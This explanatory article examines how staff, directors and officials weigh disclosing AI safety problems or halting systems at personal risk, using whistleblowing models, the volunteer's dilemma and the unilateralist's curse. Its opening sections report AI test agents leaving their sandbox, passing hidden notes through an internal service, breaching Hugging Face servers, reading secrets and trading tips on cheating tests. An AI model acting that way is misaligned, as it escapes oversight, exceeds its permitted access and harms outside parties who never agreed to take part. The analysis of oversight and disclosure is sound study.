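# Individual decisions to disclose AI safety problems or halt AI systems at personal risk

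## What are these decisions, and who has to make them?

People who work for, direct or regulate AI companies sometimes learn that an AI system may be unsafe. They have to decide whether to tell someone or stop the system, and they can lose their job, money or reputation for doing either. An incident in July 2026 put many people in that position within a few weeks. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, left a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

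### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and left out some of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked out how to leave one another notes in a shared internal service, reached the internet through it, and searched other companies' computers for answers to their test problems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

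The public first learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, described an intrusion run entirely by AI agents. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model had been used. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July they connected the two investigations and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

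People at OpenAI had seen parts of this much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the cybersecurity test, saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists that decision among the missed warnings. Then the service crashed, and on 5 July OpenAI took it offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not realize that the message board existed or what it meant, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

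Stopping the tests on 27 June probably would not have prevented the break-in by itself. OpenAI interrupted them in early July, rebuilt the service and resumed on the 7th, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company had no one who both understood the message board and had the authority to keep the tests off until it was dealt with.

OpenAI faced a separate choice about disclosure over the same summer, when officials learned that agents had also taken over a little-used German programming wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and traded tips on cheating in tests. The company did not publicly acknowledge the episode until 5 September, a day after Reuters broke the story. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied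 that its lawyers had pressed anyone, a narrower denial than the employees' charge about executives. According to La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, the company also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

### Four features of the choice

The decisions that OpenAI's staff faced share four features with those in other AI cases: the person deciding takes a personal risk, much of the effect falls on outsiders, the decision is hard to reverse, and nobody can be sure how serious the danger is.

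Personal risk can begin when a safety warning conflicts with a release schedule. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. A person who keeps pressing after an answer like that risks retaliation, meaning harm done to someone because they raised a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, harassment or blacklisting. The two sides often disagree about whether a dismissal was retaliation. When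 OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the company said they had mishandled information, while the researchers said they were fired for their outspokenness or outside contacts, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. People also risk embarrassment if they raise a false alarm, which is a disclosure or halt over a problem that turns out not to be real or serious. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told The New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted, that people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too alarmist.

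OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but Hugging Face lost code and credentials. Agents also got into a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into an account at another service. None of these outside parties knew about the test or had agreed to take part. A responder considering a stop on 27 June would therefore have had to weigh a delay that was certain for their own employer against possible harm to strangers who could not ask for protection.

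Some of these steps are harder to undo than others. OpenAI paused its tests on 5 July and had them running again two days later, so a short halt can be easy to reverse. A long halt is more disruptive. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Disclosure is harder to undo, because nobody can recall an email to a journalist, and a public resignation is nearly as final. But letting a system keep running can also have irreversible effects. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

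The uncertainty is easy to underrate in hindsight. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should" have. The second wording is more candid, but OpenAI wrote both knowing the outcome. Without knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff reviewed that spring and rightly let pass, it is hard to tell a bad judgment from a reasonable one that turned out wrong. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means someone has to justify continuing, whereas in June someone had, in effect, to justify stopping. The change also reduces the personal risk to a responder who pauses.

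### What staff, directors and officials can do

Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) gives the standard definition of whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to act. By that definition, Hugging Face's announcement was not whistleblowing, since it came from the victim, and neither was OpenAI's own statement of 21 July. The employees who talked to Reuters about the wiki were whistleblowers, and so were the two who only emailed their executives, because the executives could have acted. In AI, the word also has to cover warnings of danger where nobody has clearly done anything wrong.

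An employee's mildest option is to report a concern internally, to a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. External disclosure means taking it to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist, the public or an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a developer lets examine its models or safety practices. The best-known is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Talking to an evaluator falls awkwardly between internal reporting and external disclosure, because the company has invited the evaluator in but may not want it to hear everything.

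Staff can also refuse a task or resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quit publicly after the Hugging Face incident and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Colleagues told one another that he had only made their group chat public, according to the same Irish Times article. People who resign get attention, but they lose access to information and a voice in meetings. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who was helping AI staff to organise, asked those still employed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

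Besides reporting problems, a few employees can advise on or order a halt, which is a decision to pause, block, withdraw or cancel the training, release or use of an AI system. The responders on 27 June could advise on whether a test should continue, and those on 19 July shut it down. An on-call engineer can make this decision, as can a chief executive. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

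Directors work less closely with the AI systems, but they can question executives, demand documents, commission a review, vote on management's proposals and, where the company's rules allow, remove the people in charge. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, while a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident. A director's main difficulty is finding out about problems. If word of the message board did not reach the leaders of the July response, it had little chance of reaching directors through them, so directors often depend on an employee's internal report being passed up to them.

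Officials can demand information, warn the public or order a halt, but their powers vary by jurisdiction. After the incident, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether the company knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. The European Union has firmer powers under its AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. Nolan noted that the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the German wiki, but did not give the date.

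Orders that restrict a model are rarer. In 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government lifted them around the end of June after talks on restoring access (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill introduced that July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to shut them down. An official who uses such powers seldom stands to lose shares, but risks a career on a judgment about technology that the company understands far better.

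### How AI differs from fraud

The two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives were in a weaker position than the classic whistleblower, who reports fraud. When an accountant finds false invoices, the wrong has already happened, a statute forbids it, and an investigator can check it against the books. The employees had a worry about how closely the company watched its models, and the event that would confirm it was still months away.

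Much of what AI staff fear is legal and has not happened yet. After the wiki episode came out, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws so far passed in the United States would not have covered such events. Someone who reports a lawful danger cannot point to a broken rule and has to persuade the listener that the harm is likely. If the company responds to a warning by tightening its tests and no agent escapes, the warning looks much like a false alarm. Engineers who warn about a weak dam also face this problem, but they can usually appeal to an inspection code. OpenAI conceded, in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026), that its industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, or AI behaviour that departs from what people intended.

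The evidence of a safety problem is usually a trade secret. It consists of test logs, training records and the models' written reasoning, all stored on the company's computers. Staff commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing confidential information, and this can stop them from proving a claim. Some also face a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company even with facts that are already public, and this can stop them from making the claim at all. The law overrides such contracts only in some cases.

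Outside evaluators only partly fill the gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI set the terms, and the inquiry covered roughly the week of the breach, leaving out the agents' separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that evaluators depend on the company's goodwill for access and so have to weigh how hard to press. Evidence sometimes turns up outside the company. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack to study, and independent researchers found the wiki edits by searching the open web. This evidence was available because the agents had already reached other people's systems. While a dangerous model stays inside the laboratory, the staff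 may be the only people who can report it.

Researchers who disclose a safety problem may also struggle to find another job. Only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hire for the most specialised jobs, and their researchers share group chats and dinners. A researcher known for going to the press has perhaps half a dozen other employers to try, compared with thousands for an accountant, and all of them have secrets of their own. Scarce skills do give the researcher some bargaining power.

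AI companies also pay much of a researcher's salary in shares. Employees have already earned their vested shares, but they lose their unvested shares if they leave. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year, which would let employees sell shares that had been hard to sell. An employee who disclosed a serious danger in those months could lower the value of their own and their colleagues' savings.

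## How does the personal cost compare with the harm to others?

A small model can show which uncertainties matter most when an employee weighs her own likely loss against harm to strangers.

### One person's choice

Suppose she suspects that a system her company is about to release is dangerous, and she can either report it or say nothing. Seven quantities describe her choice:

- *q* is the chance that the problem is real.
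- *p* is the chance that speaking prevents the harm, if the problem is real.
- *H* is the harm to other people, in money.
- *W* is the cost to other people of a false alarm, such as a needless delay.
- *r* is the chance of retaliation.
- *C* is what retaliation would cost her.
- *a* is the weight she gives to other people's losses compared with her own, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same).

The expected benefit of speaking is qpH. Against that stands the chance that she is wrong, which adds an expected loss of (1 − q)W. If everyone's losses count equally, speaking is worthwhile when

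qpH − (1 − q)W > rC

The left side is the net gain to the public and the right side is the expected cost to the speaker. She bears the whole of the right side but gives the left side only the weight *a*, so she speaks only when

a × [qpH − (1 − q)W] > rC

Unless *a* is 1, some disclosures that would do more good than harm never happen.

In a hypothetical case, a problem has a 30% chance of being real, and speaking has a 10% chance of preventing it if it is. The harm would be $1 billion, and a false alarm would cost $10 million. The expected benefit of speaking is then $30 million and the expected cost of a false alarm is $7 million, so the public gains $23 million on balance. She faces a 60% chance of retaliation that would cost her $2 million, so her expected personal cost is $1.2 million. The public's expected gain is about 19 times her expected loss, but she speaks only if *a*, the weight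 she gives to the public's gain relative to her own loss, is above 1.2/23, or about 5%.

A 5% weight is more demanding than it looks, because someone who applied it throughout her life would give up $1 whenever doing so brought strangers more than $20, and most people often pass up such chances. Research on whistleblowers offers no figure for *a*, but it suggests that concern for others affects whether people report. *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards* combined a survey about imagined cases with a measure of how much people care about others' gains. That measure predicted willingness to report at least as well as the demographic and situational factors researchers usually use. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* summarises an analysis of more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal.

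The model unrealistically applies one weight to everybody. Suppose the employee weighs strangers' losses at 10% and would speak at that weight. If the cost of a false alarm fell on her colleagues, and she weighed their losses at 40% while still weighing strangers' at 10%, the left side would drop from $2.3 million to $0.2 million and she would stay silent. A research survey in *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) reports that close ties to a team can discourage people from reporting when its members are involved.

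### Which numbers are guesses

Only *q* and *r* are supported by much data, and those data come from other kinds of cases. The 30% for *q* is close to the rate in data cited by Bigus and Momsen, which show that investigators substantiated 237 of 770 external reports of financial misconduct at listed US companies between 2004 and 2014. An AI researcher may have far better or far worse evidence than the average person who made those reports. The 60% for *r* is within the 57–67% retaliation rate that Beri and Baker (2026) found among well-known whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, though these whistleblowers may not be typical.

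The 10% for *p* is a guess. At least 40% of the people in Beri and Baker's cases doubted that anyone would act on their report, but the sample includes only reports that eventually succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often reports fail. The uncertainty matters because if *p* is below about 2.3% in the example, the expected cost of a false alarm outweighs the expected benefit, and even a completely selfless person should look for another way to raise the problem.

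*H*, *W* and *C* are guesses too, and $2 million may be far too low for a senior researcher. Lost shares and a shortage of other employers raise the figure, and Beri and Baker argue that an AI company with much at stake also has more reason to retaliate. To show how much these careers can pay, they cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If retaliation would cost $20 million, the employee speaks only if *a* is above 52%. Above about $38 million, speaking is no longer worthwhile even by the first test. That last result is a reason to distrust the calculation, which treats a dollar lost by a very rich researcher as equal to a dollar lost by anyone else. If the researcher would barely notice the loss, *C* should be smaller than the dollar amount.

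The direction of these effects is better supported than their size. Bigus and Momsen describe robust evidence that people are less willing to report when they expect a higher personal cost, and several studies that found people more willing when the misconduct seemed more serious. In one result they cite that concerns actual reports, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after a large increase in unemployment insurance, which makes losing a job less costly.

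### An engineer, a director and an official

The comparison depends on the person's job. To show how it changes, the figures below hold the harm at $1 billion and use invented values for the other inputs.

| Who decides | q | p | W | r | C | Net public gain | Expected personal cost | Lowest *a* at which they act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in the example | 0.3 | 0.10 | $10m | 0.6 | $2m | $23m | $1.2m | 5% |
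| Junior engineer, internal report | 0.3 | 0.02 | $1m | 0.6 | $1m | $5.3m | $0.6m | 11% |
| Director seeking a delay | 0.2 | 0.40 | $50m | 0.3 | $5m | $40m | $1.5m | 4% |
| Official ordering a halt | 0.3 | 0.60 | $200m | 0.2 | $0.5m | $40m | $0.1m | 0.3% |

The junior engineer has less to lose than the employee in the example, but she must care roughly twice as much about others for reporting to be worthwhile, because managers are less likely to listen to her. The main safeguard against her doing harm is that an internal report costs little to check. If her false alarm cost $10 million, the net public loss would be $1 million.

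The director has more influence but knows less about the system, so *q* is lower. The official needs almost no courage in this version, but she does need to be right, because a mistaken order is so expensive. If *q* fell from 30% to 25%, the net public gain would drop from $40 million to zero. Officials and directors can also suffer for doing nothing, if the harm occurs and it comes out that they knew. The expected cost of being blamed for silence reduces the right side of the inequality, and for an official it could easily be larger than the $0.1 million already there.

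### Why money fits catastrophe badly

For an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, someone could get a usable *H* by adding up the costs of staff time, replaced credentials and lost business. It is harder to put a money value on the deaths of a large part of the population. Governments value small reductions in the risk of death by looking at what people pay for safety or the extra wages they accept for dangerous work, but there is no comparable evidence of what people would accept for the loss of a whole city. A disaster that ended organised society would also remove the markets in which money has a value.

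Very large numbers also cause problems within the model. Speaking benefits the public whenever *q* is above W/(pH + W), which is about 9% in the original example. If *H* is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, that threshold falls to one in a million. The personal cost becomes negligible in the comparison, though it is no smaller for the person who bears it. An employee who followed the rule would raise the alarm over almost anything, and after a few false alarms her managers would stop listening. The model leaves this out because it holds *p* fixed, when in practice *p* depends on how often the speaker has been wrong before.

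For harms this large, the model is probably more useful in reverse. An employee can ask how likely the problem would have to be to justify a warning, and whether her evidence suggests it is at least that likely, without pretending to know how much harm a catastrophe would do.

### When colleagues know the same thing

The discussion so far has assumed that only one employee knows about the problem, but at OpenAI an internal team had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the break-in. *Let George Do It* illustrates the difficulty when several people know of a hazard and any of them could report it. One call is enough to protect the whole group, but if each person expects someone else to make it, nobody does.

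*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of *N* people gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts bears a cost *c*, which is less than *b*. Each person therefore does best to act if nobody else does, and to stay silent otherwise.

Suppose that each person stays silent with the same probability, *s*. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless all the others stay silent too, which happens with probability s^(N−1), so she can expect b(1 − s^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. Setting them equal gives s^(N−1) = c/b, and so

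s = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that all *N* people stay silent is s^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

When acting costs half of what it gains for the person who acts, so that c/b is 0.5, the equilibrium looks like this:

| People who know | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

As the group grows, each person becomes so much less likely to act that the chance of anyone acting also falls. Waiting for someone else to act gains them nothing on average, since each person's expected payoff is still b − c, the same as if she had acted.

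The two models can be combined. For the employee in the first example, *c* is the expected personal cost of $1.2 million, and *b* is the net public gain of $23 million multiplied by *a*, the weight she gives it. If *a* is about 10%, c/b is about 0.5. She would certainly speak if she were the only one who could, but among nine colleagues who care exactly as much as she does, there is a 46% chance that nobody speaks.

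Guha (2020) points out that the game has several other equilibria in which one member of the group volunteers and the rest do not. That outcome is reliable, but the group needs a way to decide who volunteers. A company can do this by giving a named person the job. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test run, and these would have that effect if they name someone who is on duty.

When costs are unequal, the formula implies that the person with more to lose is more likely to speak. Suppose two people know about a problem, and acting would cost one of them 20% of *b* and the other 60%. Each has to stay silent just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and staying silent, so the person with the low cost stays silent 60% of the time and the person with the high cost only 20%. Hardly anyone would expect a colleague on a work visa to speak more readily than one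 with savings and a job offer, which is a good reason not to treat the formula as a forecast for people who know one another's circumstances.

### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments support part of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of different sizes and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. The theory also predicts that larger groups fail more often, but *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments, including this one, typically find no evidence for that.

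*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) had each participant play only once, in groups of 3 to about 100 people and at two levels of cost. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. The lack of a cost effect in large groups is weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted effect there is so small that an experiment could easily miss it. If the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for instance, the share of volunteers should fall from 55% to 29% in groups of three, but only from 1.6% to 0.7% in groups of a hundred. The uneven effect of group size is harder to reconcile with the theory.

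Large groups fail much less often than the theory predicts if each person is slightly more willing to volunteer. In a group of 100, the theory predicts that each person volunteers 0.7% of the time and the group fails about half the time. If each person volunteers 5% of the time instead, the group fails only 0.6% of the time. Other experiments have also found that people volunteer more often than the equilibrium implies, so large groups may do better than the formula suggests. But greater willingness to volunteer is less desirable when the alarm is false, because one overconfident person is enough to raise it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

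It is hard to know how far these results apply to an AI company. The participants knew how many others faced the same choice, while an engineer may not know whether anyone else has read the same log. The participants also did not risk their careers. One volunteer is enough in the game, but a single employee with a 10% chance of being heeded usually needs support. Several people who speak together may be more credible and harder to punish. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a similar situation, in which the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer. A larger group can then be more likely to succeed if the cost starts low enough.

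### Why the motive matters for policy

Concern for others is only one reason to speak. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) compared several theories of what motivates whistleblowers. Bigus and Momsen list the motives as clearing one's conscience, improving social welfare and imposing costs on the employer. Heyes and Kapur found that the motive affects how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how severely it should punish the offenders it catches. They also found that the regulator generally shouldn't impose the highest possible penalties or routinely pursue every complaint, even when pursuing one costs nothing.

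The model of one person's choice suggests some reasons why a regulator might ignore a tip that is free to check. An employee who wants to clear her conscience speaks once the guilt of silence outweighs rC. If speaking relieves her whether or not anyone acts, the regulator can ignore some complaints without discouraging people like her. Someone who wants to prevent harm is more sensitive to *p*, and will stop reporting if reports go nowhere. She may also hold back if the penalty would ruin the company and put innocent colleagues out of work. An employee with a grudge, however, finds a harsh and automatic penalty attractive, and may report on weak evidence to trigger it. Beri and Baker explain that if false reports succeed often enough, companies will expect a fine whatever they do and have less reason to obey the rules.

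Some whistleblowers fit more than one of these types. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive and at least 33% had a grudge, so at least a fifth had both. A regulator therefore cannot dismiss a warning because the person giving it is angry. The public may be less forgiving. Brotzeller, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers' Moral Characters* that people see a whistleblower as a hero or a traitor depending on what they think the whistleblower's motive was.

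A different model, in Arce's *Corporate Virtue*, also casts doubt on relying on penalties alone. The model assumes that colleagues can watch one another for misconduct. In the simplest version, a harsher penalty leaves the rate of misconduct unchanged because colleagues respond by watching less. Treating whistleblowers better does reduce misconduct, because colleagues are then willing to watch even when violations are rare. Arce also built a version in which the organisation's culture evolves and penalties matter again. The right penalty in that version depends partly on whether whistleblowers want to help the public or to avoid guilt by association.

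Protecting whistleblowers lowers *r* or *C*, so it should lead more people to speak up. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory and found that protection increased reporting. It did not improve detection and deterrence, as they had predicted it would, and reports without merit were only part of the reason.

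## When is it better to wait, and when should one person act alone?

An employee who suspects a danger can wait a week for a test result, or ask a colleague to read the same log, before she decides whether to speak up. Either might show her that she is wrong, but the system keeps running in the meantime.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s, in studies of whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined irreversible projects with uncertain consequences. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace the forest's uncertain future value with its average will build too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because the average leaves out the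 chance to learn more before deciding.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the benefit of waiting with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it after waiting to find out is worth 140 either way. An owner who commits today to keeping it for good therefore gets 320 or 60, while one who waits gets 320 or 140, because she can still clear it after bad news. An owner who clears it at once gives up the chance of getting 320.

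Waiting only helps if the owner learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built. That assumption often fails for AI. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face incident after it became public. If an inquiry would start only after an employee disclosed a problem, she can't learn anything from that inquiry by waiting.

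Irreversibility can be a reason to act as well as a reason to wait. A disclosure is hard to undo, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once strangers have downloaded them, or undo harm already done. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes the same conflict in pollution policy. Policymakers have a reason to wait because money spent on equipment that may prove unnecessary can't be recovered, but they also have a reason to act early because damage to an ecosystem can be permanent. So the difficulty of undoing a disclosure doesn't by itself favour silence. The decision depends on how much the person would learn by waiting and how much harm the delay would allow.

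### A rule for waiting

Suppose a test will settle, one period from now, whether the problem is real. As before, *q* is the chance that it is, *H* is the harm to others and *W* is the cost to others of a false alarm. Let *p1* be the chance that speaking now prevents the harm and *p2* the chance that speaking after the test does, if the problem is real. Speaking now has an expected public value of

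qp1H − (1 − q)W

If she waits, she speaks only when the test confirms the problem. She never raises a false alarm, and the expected value is qp2H. Waiting is better when qp2H is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

(1 − q)W > q(p1 − p2)H

The left side is the expected harm from the false alarm she avoids by waiting, and the right side is the expected harm she could have prevented by speaking sooner.

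In the earlier example, *q* was 0.3, *W* was $10 million, *H* was $1 billion and the chance of prevention was 10%, so the left side is $7 million. If waiting a week lowers the chance of prevention to 9%, the right side is $3 million and she should wait. If it lowers the chance to 5%, because the release will have gone ahead by then, the right side is $15 million and she should speak now. The two sides are equal at about 7.7%. With ten times as much harm at stake, they are equal when waiting lowers the chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so waiting for proof of a catastrophic danger makes sense only if it barely reduces the chance of prevention.

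Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 10% of real problems and wrongly confirms 20% of imaginary ones. If *p2* is 9%, waiting is then worth $22.9 million, slightly less than the $23 million from speaking at once. With a perfect test, waiting would be worth $27 million.

She also has a personal incentive to wait. If she speaks now, she risks retaliation whether or not she is right, at an expected cost of $1.2 million. If she waits, she runs that risk only if the test confirms the problem, which lowers the expected cost to $0.36 million. When *p2* is 5% and waiting costs the public $8 million on average, an employee who gives strangers' losses 10% of the weight of her own would value speaking now at $1.10 million and waiting at $1.14 million. She would therefore wait, and could sincerely describe her decision as prudent.

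The value of waiting may also matter less than uncertainty in the basic estimates. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests which found that the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating what the forests were worth. An employee unsure whether *q* is 3% or 30% should probably narrow that range before she refines her estimate of *p2*.

### The unilateralist's curse

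If several colleagues have seen the same evidence and none has acted, someone considering disclosure may learn something from their inaction. They may be afraid, or each may expect another to speak, as in the volunteer's dilemma. They may also have concluded that disclosure would do harm.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when each member of a group can act alone and all of them want only the common good. One of its examples is the disclosure of how a hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew this, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that the secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. The secret would have come out even if everyone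 else who knew it had opposed publication.

In their model, an act has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly 16% of the time. If four people can each act, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The act happens too often, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the person with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of ten estimates is usually too high.

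*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse to talk someone else out of acting. But the curse also applies to the release that a whistleblower objects to. If several companies could each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Armstrong (2016) made a similar point in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* about large technology companies, which can put a product in front of so many people that regulators may be unable to withdraw it. He argued that such a company shouldn't rely on its own first judgement.

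### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, and their model shows roughly how much each could help. If the ten people share their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a harmful act drops from 82% to less than 0.1%. A majority vote lowers it to about 0.2%. If they agree to let one of them decide for the group, the chance is 16%, which is one person's error rate. It doesn't matter much who decides, and the paper considers choosing by an arbitrary trait such as height.

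An employee can't always share evidence, because they may not know who else has seen it, and they may still be deciding whether to tell more people. For example, someone with evidence that a model can help make a weapon can't ask the whole industry whether to reveal how, because asking could reveal the method.

An employee who can't consult anyone can still require stronger evidence before she acts. In a version of the model where good and bad acts are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if her estimate of the act's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Similarly, careful bidders at an auction bid less because they know that the winner is usually the person who overvalued the item.

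*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends this reasoning to a risky scientific paper that any of several researchers could write. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else writes it. In that case, the others presumably all thought it harmful, so she should stay silent. But if they all reason like this, their silence is no longer evidence of their opinions, and she loses her reason to stay silent. Each researcher with a favourable impression should therefore write the paper only some of the time, which is about 15% of the time if there are 15 researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time. This strategy reduces the chance that a harmful paper appears from 99%, when everyone follows her own impression, to about 43%, but if the researchers can talk to each other and vote, it falls to 2%.

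People don't seem to reason this way by themselves. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants usually acted alone too often. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome held them back somewhat when few people could act and participants knew the stakes were high.

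In one of these experiments, each member of a group received a private hint about which of two boxes held a prize, and any member could force the group to open the second box. Baldava built a simulation in *Unilateralist* that approximates the results. In groups of three, people wanted to be about 76% sure before forcing the choice, which is close to the best strategy. In groups of ten, they should have wanted to be about 90% sure, but their threshold hardly changed. The prize was a dollar at most and nobody could lose a job, so the result is better evidence of how people allow for group size than of how readily employees disclose.

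### When deference makes things worse

The obvious objection to this restraint is that it would have silenced people whom many now admire. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the US war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against him. They reply that people may remember the lone acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. Including outsiders would have allowed Ellsberg's leak, but it makes the rule much looser, since almost anyone can imagine a group of voters who agree with her.

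*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and conformity already hold people back, so an extra rule to defer to others would mostly suppress useful acts. This seems right for an AI researcher who could lose her career and her shares, but it is less persuasive for someone who can post a dangerous technique anonymously and without personal risk.

Deference also fails when the group's opinions aren't independent. If all ten people in the model make the same error because they rely on the same misleading log, a majority vote is wrong 16% of the time instead of 0.2%, so nine colleagues who disagree with her may provide no more evidence than one. *The problem of graceful deference* claims that many people working to reduce the risk from AI deferred to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential thinker on the subject, and that as a result the field put too much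 into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build the most powerful systems. This is one insider's judgement and is hard to test, but employees of a single AI company could easily err together because they share managers and a financial stake.

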